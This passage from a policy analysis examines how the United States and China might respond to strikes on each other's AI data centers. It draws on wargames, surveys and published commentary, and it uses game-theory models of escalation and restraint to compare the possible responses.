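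Players' beliefs about AGI affected how much risk they would take. Those who thought whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. They gave more serious thought to options that might help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about the dangers of the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

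This is the best evidence from human players for the parity motive. It shows that people who believe the prize is decisive can accept a more dangerous policy before anyone has attacked them. An attack on their own data centers would presumably make them more tempted to accept one. But six discussions among invited participants cannot show how often an American government would give in to that temptation. The players were also choosing how to compete, not how to retaliate.

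CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis simulations from early 2023 in which the players had at least ten years' experience in national security. The designers varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had built AI into its armed forces and agencies, but this had no observable effect on the players' strategy. However, these players faced a rival with somewhat better tools, whereas the RAND players faced one that might soon win the race outright. Beliefs about AI have also changed since early 2023.

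In a wargame, a non-military move can raise the risk of a military reply. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of the game Intelligence Rising played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China to slow its AI development. The moderator told them that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most of the most advanced chips are made. Because the moderator made that link, it is evidence of what the game's designers consider plausible.

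CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a tabletop game held on 21 July 2026 with members of two US House committees. The members weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, according to *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Wargames rarely have real legislators as players, but a single exercise without a comparison group cannot show which feature of an attack changed their minds.

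In one informal tabletop game about advanced AI, conventional missiles destroyed data centers and much of the world's compute. So people who think about an AI race do consider such strikes, but one game is too little evidence to estimate how often they would launch one or how the victim would usually respond.

### From respondents to leaders

Most of these studies measured ordinary people's reactions within minutes of reading or watching something. Shandler and colleagues deliberately asked the retaliation questions immediately after the video. A government usually has longer to respond. Ukraine took fifteen days to answer the first strike on a data center in Kyiv. By then the anger may have faded, or a second and third attack may have renewed it.

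Leaders also know things that respondents do not, such as which enemy targets their forces can reach and what the enemy might do next, and they have more to lose personally if they choose badly. Experienced players may therefore be a better guide than the public, but they don't have to live with the consequences of a nuclear strike or risk losing an election by backing down. Surveys remain useful because leaders in a democracy expect voters to judge them. An American survey is much weaker evidence about what Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would do.

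A more basic limitation is that none of the surveys asked people to choose between the attacker's data centers, its refineries and its air bases. Respondents chose between or rated doing nothing, sanctions, cyberattacks and air strikes, and the researchers seldom specified what the air strikes would hit beyond calling the target military or civilian. The surveys can suggest how much force a public would tolerate after such an attack, but the preference for retaliating in kind over hitting another target is still inferred from Schelling's theory and Ukraine's behaviour in October.

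## How might the United States and China answer a strike on their data centers?

The United States and China own most of the world's AI compute and are the most likely rivals in a race to AGI. Neither is known to have struck the other's data centers, so a forecast has to be based on what people in the two countries have said, what each side could lose, and how governments have responded to comparable attacks.

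### A proposal in Washington

In late August 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, published *Superpowers and AGI* at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines how it would change the rivalry with China. One of its nine recommendations is that officials rehearse an American intervention against a Chinese AGI project, to work out what would justify one and what form it could take. Another is that they prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

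Stokes describes possible interventions ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and physical strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before the AGI is finished. At an online event on 3 September, he said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such steps.

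The French technology site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him as calling bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. He was less worried about hacking, and Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes his view that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The survey experiments on hacking are consistent with this view, but most of their respondents were American, and here China's government would be the one deciding how to respond.

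William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, objected that any such strike could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He also thought it reckless to hit data centers over how China might or might not use them later. When Ukraine hit Yandex, it could point to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, but a preventive strike would not be a response to anything China had done, so China would see it only as an unprovoked attack on its territory.

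The report itself gives two reasons to doubt that a strike would be worth the risk. First, AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might fail. Second, the arrival of AGI may be neither distinct nor observable, in which case Washington could not tell when to launch a preventive strike.

It also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. If that is right, Chinese leaders who lost a data center might care less about losing the race to AGI than about a foreign missile hitting China.

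### An answer from Beijing

Hu Xijin (2026), the retired editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, replied on 4 September in a column for the news site ifeng.com. He argued that China should treat any American strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate without hesitation. He wrote as a private citizen and noted that neither American nor Chinese officials discuss such scenarios in public.

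In the retaliation Hu describes, China would choose targets among American military bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific. He considers that an insufficient response to an attack on the Chinese mainland, so China would also have to hit targets in the American homeland with conventionally armed intercontinental ballistic missiles. He wrote that one such missile costs no more than a few hundred million yuan, which China could well afford. That is tens of millions of dollars, far less than a large AI site costs.

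Hu proposes an answer in kind, but he mainly wants to match the location of the attack. The only data centers he mentions are in the Asia-Pacific. For the American homeland he mentions only "targets", and his rule is that an attack on the Chinese mainland exposes the American mainland. An American official who expected China to retaliate only against data centers could therefore be badly surprised.

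Hu's choice of weapon is the most dangerous part of his plan. American officers could mistake the approaching missile for a nuclear one, and a Chinese announcement might not reassure them in the half hour or so before it landed. Hu makes the problem worse by also calling for China to put more than 1,000 nuclear warheads into service as soon as possible.

He says he wants to prevent a war. He argues that Washington might risk a strike if it thought China would not hit back, so China has to make people like Stokes afraid even to consider one. Because the column was written to frighten American strategists, it is poor evidence of what the Chinese government would do. But it shows that a prominent nationalist can present strikes on the American homeland as the natural response, which would make a milder response harder to defend at home.

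Other Chinese commentary was calmer. Chinesepress.com (2026), a Chinese-language site in Canada, published an article condemning the proposal as reckless but noting that a think-tank report is not American policy. Kankan News (2026) reported the reaction of Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, under a headline attributing the talk of attacks to American anxiety. Hu took the report more seriously because Stokes might return to government and because CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later ran Asia policy in the White House.

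### What the two governments have said

The Chinese government is not known to have responded to the CNAS report. Its closest statement came in March, after reports that the Pentagon was talking with leading companies about using AI tools to search China's power grids and other sensitive networks for weaknesses it could exploit in a conflict. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), spokeswoman Mao Ning called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace. Sina News (2026) reported that another spokesman, Lin Jian, said in August that an American statement accusing Chinese hackers lacked evidence and turned the truth upside down.

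These exchanges suggest how the two governments would react in the first days after a suspected covert attack. If Washington accused China of corrupting a training run, Beijing would probably deny it and demand proof. If a Chinese data center lost power for no obvious reason, officials who had spent months warning about American reconnaissance of the grid might suspect Washington, even if the cause was a failed transformer.

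The United States government is not known to have said how it would answer an attack on data centers at home. CSIS has proposed that it declare a policy on attacks against data, which implies that it had none. Fortune (2026) quotes David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, as calling data "a strategic asset" because the Pentagon will need it to connect its missiles, aircraft, drones and satellites. A president who agreed could more easily describe the loss of a commercial data center as an attack on the armed forces.

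Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Yam News (2026) reported that the first formal dialogue on AI safety was planned for mid-September and would cover subjects including attacks by hackers using AI. If the channel stayed open during a crisis, each government could use it to ask whether the other had caused a data center failure before retaliating.

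### How much compute each side could lose

No official count of the world's AI chips exists, so each country's share is an estimate. The United States had about three quarters of the performance, and China about 15%, in a sample of large AI computing clusters that Epoch AI compiled in early 2025. The sample covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide theirs.

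Spending gives a more recent indication. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, about 2% of the country's economic output. Companies and governments worldwide will spend almost $1 trillion on data centers. About two thirds of the money therefore comes from American companies, but this share is a poor guide to where the data centers are, because part of the money pays for buildings in other countries.

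Northern Virginia has the world's densest cluster of data centers, and a single fault there can spread widely. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), a glitch at an Amazon data center in the area on 20 October 2025 triggered more than 6.5 million website outages and disrupted banks, logistics and government operations. The largest AI training sites are more dispersed, in states such as Indiana and Texas, but each holds a great deal of compute.

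China's compute may be growing more concentrated. In early September 2026, Yam News listed a report that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, planned to spend nearly a trillion yuan on AI data centers and add five to six gigawatts in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei already has a site at Horinger. That would be at least five times the power supplied for computing at New Carlisle. If ByteDance builds it, China would have far more compute to lose, and an enemy would more easily know where to look for it.

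Both countries also use data centers abroad. American companies own some across the Asia-Pacific and the Gulf, which is why Hu could put them on his list, and China can attack these without striking US territory. Chinese companies have rented chips in foreign data centers. If the United States bombed one of those, it would be striking a third country, perhaps a friendly one, and it could end the rental with a legal order instead. No reliable figure exists for the share of either country's compute that lies abroad. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, expects huge AI campuses to become high-value targets and new data center hubs to change defense planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific.

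### What would count as an equal answer?

It is harder to match a strike when the two countries have unequal amounts of compute. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States has 10 units and China has 3, a ratio of about 3.3 to 1. If each loses 2 units, the United States has 8 left and China has 1, so the ratio rises to 8 to 1. If each loses half, the ratio doesn't change, but the United States loses 5 units and China only 1.5.

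The United States could call the first exchange even, since both sides lost the same number of chips, worth about the same amount. China would answer that it had lost two thirds of its compute while the United States lost a fifth. In the second exchange, China could say that both sides had suffered equally, and the United States would reply that it had lost more than three times as much as China.

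A third measure is the lead in time. Suppose that the United States, with 10 units of compute, can train a decisive model in six months, and that training time is inversely proportional to compute. With 3 units, China needs 20 months, so the American lead is 14 months. If both sides lose half their compute, the United States needs 12 months and China 40, which doubles the lead to 28 months even though the ratio of their compute is the same. China could therefore object to an exchange that looks fair by that ratio, the measure it prefers.

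The table shows how much the victim would have to destroy in return under each of the three measures if a first strike destroyed 2 units. The amounts are rounded.

| What the victim wants to match | United States lost 2, destroys in China | China lost 2, destroys in the United States |
|---|---:|---:|
| The same number of units | 2 | 2 |
| The same share of the other's stock | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| The old lead in months | 0.2 | 8.7 |

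The United States has more compute than China, so whoever strikes first, it does better by counting the units destroyed, while China does better by counting the share of each country's compute destroyed. If the United States is the victim, counting units allows it a reply more than three times as large as China would consider fair. If China is the victim, matching the share it lost means destroying two thirds of all American compute, which no US government would accept as proportionate.

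The disagreement would be worse in practice, because each government would have to estimate the other's stock and the damage to it. The owner would have strong reasons to exaggerate the loss in public or to hide it.

Repeated exchanges favor the larger side. If each round destroys 2 units on both sides, China runs out in the second round and the United States still has 6. China therefore has much more to fear from a threat to keep matching strikes than the United States does, which gives China a reason to look for targets other than data centers.

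The satellite argument seems to point the other way. It was that the United States should avoid trading strikes in kind because it depends more on what it would lose. Both arguments can be right, because the United States could have more chips left than China after such an exchange and still suffer more, if its banks, offices and armed forces had come to rely more heavily on AI than China's.

### If the United States struck a Chinese data center

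If American missiles destroyed a large AI site on the Chinese mainland during peacetime, and Washington admitted it, China could respond in ways that differ in how fast they work and how much of the American lead they would remove.

A mirror strike on the American mainland would match the original attack in target and place. But China would have to fire at a nuclear power's homeland with weapons that could be mistaken for nuclear ones, and destroying one site would not come close to restoring the old ratio of American to Chinese compute. American-owned data centers in Asia are easier to reach, but they are in countries that may have had nothing to do with the attack, and striking them would give those countries' governments grounds to help the United States. In the example, China lost much less compute than it would have to destroy to restore the ratio, so a mirror strike would work better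 as a signal than as a way to recover its position.

A cyberattack carries less risk of starting a war, and China may already have the access it needs. The Hoover Institution's *US Lead in the AI Race with China Is Rapidly Narrowing* lists a WIRED programme from August on Chinese "digital bombs" in American civilian infrastructure. Beijing denies such accusations. If China answered a missile with a cyberattack, though, the public might never see it, and Chinese leaders would have Hu's readers to satisfy. People would certainly notice if China turned off the power somewhere in the United States, but that might endanger lives when the American strike had perhaps killed only a few technicians.

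Of China's possible responses, export controls have the strongest precedent. On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its limits on selling China chip-making equipment and advanced memory. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, optics and ammunition. In April 2025 China responded to new American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and some carmakers outside China had to pause production for lack of rare-earth magnets.

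The same controls could slow American AI. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that data centers depend on transformers, copper cabling, rare earth magnets and fiber optics. Chinascope's *Huanqiu Editorial* summarises an argument in the Chinese edition of *Global Times*, Hu's old newspaper, that American AI data centers depend on Chinese power equipment. The *Global Times* article cited a Bloomberg report that nearly half the AI data centers planned in the United States for the year might face delays or cancellation because electrical components were scarce. *Global Times* has an interest in making the dependence sound severe, but a Chinese ban would restrict equipment that American builders were already short of.

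An export ban would let China pursue parity without firing a missile. If the United States planned to expand its compute from 10 units to 20 within a year, and a ban delayed half the new sites, it would end the year with 15. China would have denied it 5 units, more than twice what China had lost. But a ban would work slowly. Existing data centers would keep running, American companies would look for other suppliers, and a model close to completion would still be finished. Chinese exporters would also lose sales.

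Pressure on Taiwan's chip plants could do much greater harm. They make most of the world's most advanced chips, including those American companies buy for AI. A blockade would leave the American stock at 10 units and stop most of its growth, while China went on making less advanced chips on the mainland. If the Chinese government believed compute would determine which country leads this century, it would see the plants as the most valuable target within reach.

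A blockade of Taiwan is the Chinese response most likely to turn a single strike into a long war. Taiwan would not have attacked anyone, the United States might fight to break the blockade, and Japan could hardly stay out of a war fought partly from bases on its soil. A blockade would also hurt China. It would wreck a chip industry that China hopes to control, on an island it regards as its own territory, and Chinese factories would soon run short of the ordinary chips they buy from Taiwan. Beijing might choose something milder, such as inspecting cargo ships for a few weeks, to remind Washington of what it could do. A full blockade is more plausible if Chinese leaders were already planning to move against Taiwan and treated the American attack as their reason to start.

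The remaining option, which Hu put first, is to strike American bases in the region. If missiles or aircraft from one of them took part in the attack, that base is an obvious target, and hitting it would also make a second attack harder. The strike might kill hundreds of people, and striking a base in Japan or South Korea would bring in an American ally.

Iran faced a similar choice in June 2025, after American bombers hit its nuclear sites, which were also part of a technology programme rather than an army. Two days later, after giving warning, it fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Iran said it had fired as many missiles as the Americans had dropped bombs, which let it call the reply equal although the missiles did far less damage. Nobody was reported killed, and a ceasefire followed within a day. The calm lasted only eight months, but the episode shows that a government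 can answer a preventive strike on its homeland by hitting a base abroad instead of the other side's equivalent sites.

China is much stronger than Iran was, so its leaders may feel less need to choose a reply that Washington can ignore. The bombers in that raid flew from Missouri. If the United States struck a Chinese data center the same way, the launching base would be in the American homeland and would house nuclear-capable aircraft. Retaliating against it would be far more dangerous than retaliating against an airfield in the Pacific.

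China's most likely answer to an open American missile strike is a conventional attack on one or more American bases in the western Pacific, together with immediate export bans and cyberattacks. It seems more likely than not that China would use some military force, because a foreign government would have bombed its mainland without provocation. The predicted choice of target deserves low confidence, because it rests on one precedent from a different country, a columnist's opinions, and the practical advantages of hitting forces within China's reach. If the United States had sabotaged the site covertly, China would more likely respond with only export controls and hacking.

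### If China struck an American data center

China might attack an American-owned data center in a third country, as Iran did, or one inside the United States.

The second would be a much greater shock. Kim and Colby (2023) warned in *No Sanctuary* that even a small, well-targeted Chinese strike on the United States could do devastating harm, both directly and to the country's ability to wage a war. Colby now runs policy at the Pentagon, and officials who share his view might see a missile strike on one data center as the start of a wider campaign against the homeland and want to destroy the forces that could continue it.

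The United States is better placed than China to make a mirror strike. It has long-range bombers and submarines, and by the arithmetic above it could destroy most of China's smaller stock without exhausting its own. That ease is also a reason for caution, because American commanders might think they were destroying 2 units in return for 2, while Chinese leaders saw an attempt to finish off their AI industry and keep the lead for good. The United States might also not know which sites matter most. In September, Stokes was asking agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need, which suggests that nobody had a list ready.

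The United States could launch a cyberattack on Chinese data centers without firing missiles at the Chinese mainland. This would be a natural response if China had used hackers. After a missile strike in Indiana, a cyberattack would probably supplement other retaliation, because voters who had seen a building burn would expect a visible response.

Sanctions would come quickly, since the president can order them within hours. But the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so it could not use that restriction as a new penalty. Washington could still cut off the less advanced chips it allows, stop Chinese companies from renting American-designed chips abroad, and press its allies to stop servicing China's chip-making machines. Like the Chinese mineral bans, these steps would slow the growth of the attacker's compute but would not reduce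 what it already has.

The United States has used financial sanctions less against China, and they could hurt it more. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. China has much larger foreign reserves, and its banks finance a large part of world trade, so excluding the biggest of them from the dollar system would also hurt American importers and investors. China would almost certainly respond by banning mineral exports, which would leave the United States short of transformers and magnets while it tried to rebuild its data center.

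Taiwan's chip plants give the United States limited leverage over China. Washington could ask Taiwan to stop selling chips to mainland customers, though it would not attack the plants. For the most advanced AI chips, this would add little to existing controls. For the ordinary chips in phones and cars, it would hurt China considerably, and Taiwan's companies as well. Beijing might respond by threatening the island, where the United States has more to lose. Most of the replacement chips for a destroyed American site would have to come from Taiwan's plants, so Washington would have a strong interest in keeping Taiwan out of the dispute.

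If the United States wanted to prevent another attack, striking Chinese forces would make sense. The unit that fired the missiles would be the most relevant target, but it would probably be on the mainland, and some Chinese missile units can use either nuclear or conventional warheads. American planners might prefer to strike warships or China's bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea, which house few civilians and are far from China's nuclear forces. Among the targets available to the United States, these are the most similar to the Pacific bases on Hu's list.

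The more computing capacity the United States had left after a strike, the less urgently it would need to respond. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends deterring conflict over AI by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the steps that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. If companies could move a training run to other sites within days, China would gain little from destroying one site, and a president could take weeks to decide how to respond. A country that had put half its compute on one campus might feel it had to retaliate before its rival pulled ahead.

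If China attacked a data center on American soil, the United States would most likely respond with a conventional strike on Chinese forces outside mainland China, along with financial sanctions and cyberattacks. A strike on a Chinese data center is a less likely but still serious possibility. The United States is more likely to retaliate in kind than China is to strike a data center on the American mainland after an attack on its own, because the United States has the means and would gain a greater compute advantage from the exchange. Retaliation in kind would be even more likely if the president believed that AGI was months away.

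An attack on an American-owned site in Asia that killed nobody would more probably bring sanctions and hacking. In 2019, Trump cancelled air strikes on Iran after it had shot down an American drone, which suggests that a president may choose a response that kills nobody when an attack has destroyed only expensive equipment. Iran's strikes on Amazon help little here, because the United States was already at war with Iran and did not have to decide separately how to respond. These forecasts all assume that the United States and China are at peace before the attack. If they were already fighting over Taiwan, each would be hitting the other's bases and ships, and the loss of a data center might change only which targets were hit the next day.

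## Which answers would contain the exchange, and which would widen it?

After a state answers a strike, the attacker may respond in turn. Game theorists study such sequences with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In the example the political scientist Robert Axelrod gives in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, but two defectors each earn less than two cooperators.

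Two states that can each destroy the other's data centers cooperate by leaving them alone and defect by striking one. If they faced this choice only once, each would be tempted to strike. But if they expect to face it again and don't know which time will be the last, a state that strikes today may lose more later than it gains now.

Axelrod invited experts to write programs that would play this game against one another many times. The simplest entry, tit for tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. It also won a second tournament, although the entrants knew the first one's results. He attributed its success to four properties: it never defects first, it answers a defection, it forgives once the other player cooperates again, and its behaviour is easy to recognise. A government following this rule would never be the first to hit a data center,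 would answer each strike with one of its own, and would stop when the enemy stopped.

His main example from real war was the Western Front in 1915, where soldiers often held their fire as long as the other side did the same. One soldier wrote that his side could easily have shelled the ration wagons crowding the road behind the enemy's trenches, but that the enemy would then have stopped rations from reaching his side. The same small units faced each other for months, so either could punish the other for opening fire.

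That kind of restraint depends on both players expecting more rounds. If they know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and therefore no reason to cooperate in the round before. A government that expects a rival to win lasting dominance with superintelligence next year may think very few rounds are left.

### One mistaken strike

Suppose two states, A and B, are at peace and both follow tit for tat. A fire destroys one of A's data centers, and A wrongly blames B. A strikes one of B's sites the next month. B, which did nothing, strikes back the month after, and the two keep taking turns indefinitely. Each government believes it had cause for every strike. In the money game, each now alternates between $5 and nothing, averaging $2.50 a round instead of the $3 it earned at peace. A second mistake might end the feud, or leave both sides striking every round and earning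 $1 each.

*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit for tat performs drastically worse even when errors are extremely rare. If every move has the same small chance of going wrong, two tit-for-tat players will in the long run spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations of moves. With the payoffs above, their average is then (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4, or $2.25, which is what they would earn by tossing coins. Making errors rarer delays the decline, but the long-run average is still $2.25.

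Tit for tat still came first when the original tournament was rerun with a 1% chance of misreading each move. This doesn't contradict Molander, because many competing programs were less forgiving and did worse. In experiments with people, described in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar also found that unintended errors reduced cooperation when a partner followed strict tit for tat.

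A third party may also cause the mistake on purpose. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) revives nuclear strategists' old worry about a "catalytic" war, one that a third party deliberately sets off between two nuclear-armed states. With data centers, a third party has an extra motive, because if the United States and China destroyed each other's compute, every other country with an AI industry would gain ground on both. A saboteur would have to deceive only one of the two governments once, because tit-for-tat retaliation would then keep the exchange going.

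### What forgiveness costs

Molander's remedy is to add some unconditional generosity, which means sometimes cooperating even after the other side has defected. He found that a player can do this without inviting exploitation. We can estimate how much generosity is safe from the same payoffs. One extra defection against a cooperating player earns $2 more than cooperating would. If the other player retaliates and then makes peace, the defector loses $3 in the next round. The other player must therefore retaliate at least two times in three to make the defection unprofitable, and can forgive up to a third of the time. At that rate, a single mistaken strike leads on average to two more before one side chooses not to retaliate.

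A player can also be lenient more predictably, by not retaliating for the first defection. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber ran experiments with human players and deliberately introduced errors, and the successful strategies were lenient in this way. Another remedy is contrition, in which a player who defected by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to errors, but contrition restores cooperation even faster among players who have.

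For a government, contrition would mean admitting that its forces or hackers had hit a data center by mistake, then accepting the loss of one of its own without striking back. Leaders would dislike explaining this to voters, but it would do far less damage than a feud, and only the side at fault would have to hold back.

A state that forgives a strike on its data centers may lose tens of billions of dollars and months of work on a new model, far more than the few dollars a player loses by forgiving a defection. If its rival learns that it always forgives the first attack, the rival can plan to strike once without facing retaliation, and in a close race one strike might be enough to win. One entry in the second tournament exploited overly patient opponents in this way. It defected at the start to test the other player, and if the other player didn't retaliate, it kept defecting every other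 move. A program that retaliated only after two defections in a row therefore never responded to it.

Axelrod drew the opposite lesson from his tournaments. He advised answering a provocation promptly but in moderation, because a long silence suggests that defection works. In his original tournaments, though, every player knew exactly what the other had done. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the speed of the reply depends on how clear the offence is. A government that has watched a missile arrive from its rival's territory has little reason to treat it as an error. But if it has lost a training run to what may be sabotage, a software fault or a third country's hackers, it has good reason to wait for a second incident.

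### When both sides count honestly and get it wrong

An exchange can also grow without any mistaken strike, because each side knows its own losses better than the other's. The victim sees its ruined chips, lost training time and lost customers, but has to guess at the damage it did in return, which the enemy may be hiding.

Suppose the first strike does one unit of harm, and each side tries to match the harm it suffered but overestimates it by 20%. The first answer does 1.2 units. The attacker perceives this as 1.44 and does that much in return. Each state thinks its answers are proportionate, but the *n*th answer does 1.2ⁿ units, so the tenth is about 6.2 times as harmful as the first strike. By then the two states have done about 32 units of harm between them.

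Now suppose each side answers with 80% of the harm it perceives. Each answer is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 times the size of the strike before it, so the exchange shrinks slowly. The tenth answer is about two thirds the size of the first strike, and the total, including the first strike, is about nine units. If both sides answered with half of the harm they perceived, the fifth answer would be about 8% of the size of the first strike.

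One side can keep the exchange from growing on its own, but it has to hold back more than it would if both sides showed restraint. If both sides overrate their losses by 20% and the enemy retaliates in full for the harm it perceives, the restrained side must keep its response below about 69% of the harm it perceives, because 1 / (1.2 × 1.2) is roughly 0.69.

The 20% figure is invented, and real governments don't set their replies by formula. They may disagree about which strike came first, as Putin and Zelensky did, or about whether to measure damage in chips, share of each country's compute, or months of delay. The model does show that good intentions aren't enough to contain the exchange, because a rule of exact equality leaves no margin for error.

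The discount can improve the attacker's relative position in an AI race. An attacker that destroys 10 units of compute and loses only eight gains two units on its victim. If it cares mainly about relative position, a reply meant to calm the exchange may make another strike look worthwhile. A victim that wants to restore parity will therefore choose a larger reply than one that wants to end the fighting.

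### Hostages that can be used only once

A state can deter an enemy by threatening to destroy something the enemy values, but only while that thing still exists. If the state answers a strike on its data centers by destroying one of the enemy's, it shows that it is willing to carry out its threats, but it has one fewer data center left to threaten.

An exchange confined to data centers is likely to spread to other targets if it lasts long enough, because the victim can no longer threaten sites it has already destroyed. Suppose the attacker owns five large sites worth 10 units each and would gain 15 units from striking again. At first the victim can threaten 50 units of harm. After destroying four of the sites in retaliation, it can threaten only 10, which is less than the attacker would gain. To deter a fifth attack, the victim has to threaten something else, such as ports, power stations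 or air bases. By then it has probably lost several of its own sites, so it also has less reason to keep data centers out of the fighting.

The decline may not be so regular. An owner may value its last two sites more than it valued any two of the original five, because all its remaining work depends on them. It may also build more, as the Gulf states are doing, which gives its enemy new sites to threaten.

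A state can keep its leverage for longer by choosing a reply that it can stop or reverse. If it temporarily suspends the supply of spare parts to the attacker's data centers, it puts pressure on the attacker without destroying anything, and it can offer to resume the supply in return for peace. It would lose that option by burning down a data center, because it could not offer to restore the building and its chips.

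### Time to wait

A victim whose forces are intact can wait, because its bombers and submarines can do as much damage next month as tonight. It can use the time to establish who attacked, measure its losses and find out whether the attacker intends to stop. If its intelligence services are 80% sure of the culprit on the first day and 98% sure a month later, waiting cuts the chance of hitting the wrong country from 20% to 2%.

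Waiting loosens the link between the offence and the reprisal, as Schelling warned, and it can weaken a claim of self-defence. The government can reduce the first problem by immediately naming the attack and announcing that it will respond, while it decides how to do so.

A state whose data centers were struck may feel unable to wait before replying in two situations. If its armed forces relied on the lost compute, they may be getting weaker. If the attacker is about to finish a decisive AI model, a reply in three months could come too late to restore parity. The second danger is easy to exaggerate under stress, since nobody can be sure that a particular model will be decisive.

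### Comparing the five answers

An exchange is easier to contain if both sides can see the limits of the reply, the attacker knows what it must do to end it, few people die, neither side gains by moving first, and the attacker still has something to lose. The table gives a rough judgement of each of the victim's options based on these five tests.

| Answer | Is the limit visible? | Is it clear what would end it? | Deaths | Does moving first pay? | What can the attacker still lose? |
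|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror strike | Yes for one strike, no for a campaign | Usually, if both agree who began | Probably few | Only for a lead in AI | Fewer data centers each round |
| Other economic targets | Seldom | Only if the victim explains it | From none to very many | Little | Most of its economy |
| Military targets | If confined to the unit that attacked | Often not | Probably some or many | Yes, once forces seem at risk | Its economy, but fewer forces |
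| Nuclear threat | Yes, at actual nuclear use | Only with a precise demand | None unless it fails | Yes, if nuclear forces look vulnerable | Everything |
| Restraint or sanctions | Yes | Yes, if sanctions carry conditions | Usually none | Perhaps, if no force will follow | Nearly everything |

Restraint contains the exchange best in the short run, but it may invite a second strike. Sanctions with stated conditions reduce that danger, especially if the victim also says what military reply it is holding back. This combination suits a first attack that killed nobody, when there is some doubt about who carried it out. It suits an AI race less well, because the attacker keeps its lead until the sanctions work.

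Among forceful responses, a single prompt strike on the attacker's own data centers, somewhat smaller than the original attack, has the best chance of ending the exchange. The choice of target makes the reason for the strike clear, and few people need die. But only the first one or two such strikes have this advantage. A campaign to restore parity in compute has no clear stopping point, and it quickly destroys the data centers whose possible loss gives the attacker a reason to hold back. Striking data centers also does little against an attacker such as Iran, which had hardly any compute to lose.

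Strikes on economic targets vary widely in how much they escalate a conflict. Hitting an unoccupied fuel depot would probably widen it less than cutting off a city's heating in winter. The main weakness of these replies is that the original attacker may not connect them with its own strike or know when the victim will consider its retaliation complete. A shared name for the targets both sides would spare can help, as "energy" did in the talks over Russian refineries and Ukrainian power stations, though neither of those ceasefires held.

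A strike on the unit that launched the attack has a clear rationale and may prevent the next attack. It becomes dangerous when the attacker can't tell whether the victim will stop at that unit. The attacker's commanders may then feel pressure to fire their other missiles before they lose them.

*Strategic Preemption* gives a formula for that pressure. In a nuclear standoff, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

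V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, D is the damage if it does not, and I is a fixed loss from acting. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, the prize must be worth at least 1,020 when the chance of disarming the enemy is 50%, and at least 100,000 when it is 1%. A strike on data centers alone has almost no chance of disarming a nuclear power, so by this reasoning it should rarely look attractive.

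The same paper argues that a race to AGI lacks this protection, because the winner would dominate the loser so completely that the loser could not hit back. But until one side wins, a state that has lost its data centers can still launch its missiles. Striking first is tempting only if the attacker expects to finish its AGI before the victim responds, or doubts that the victim will dare to respond.

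A nuclear threat is the worst answer by these tests, even though making one kills nobody. The line at nuclear use is clear, but putting forces on alert creates danger before anyone reaches it. An attacker that thinks its own nuclear forces are vulnerable may consider using them first. The threat also turns a dispute over data centers into one over the survival of both countries, which makes it harder to see a small concession as enough.

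### Can MAIM stay limited?

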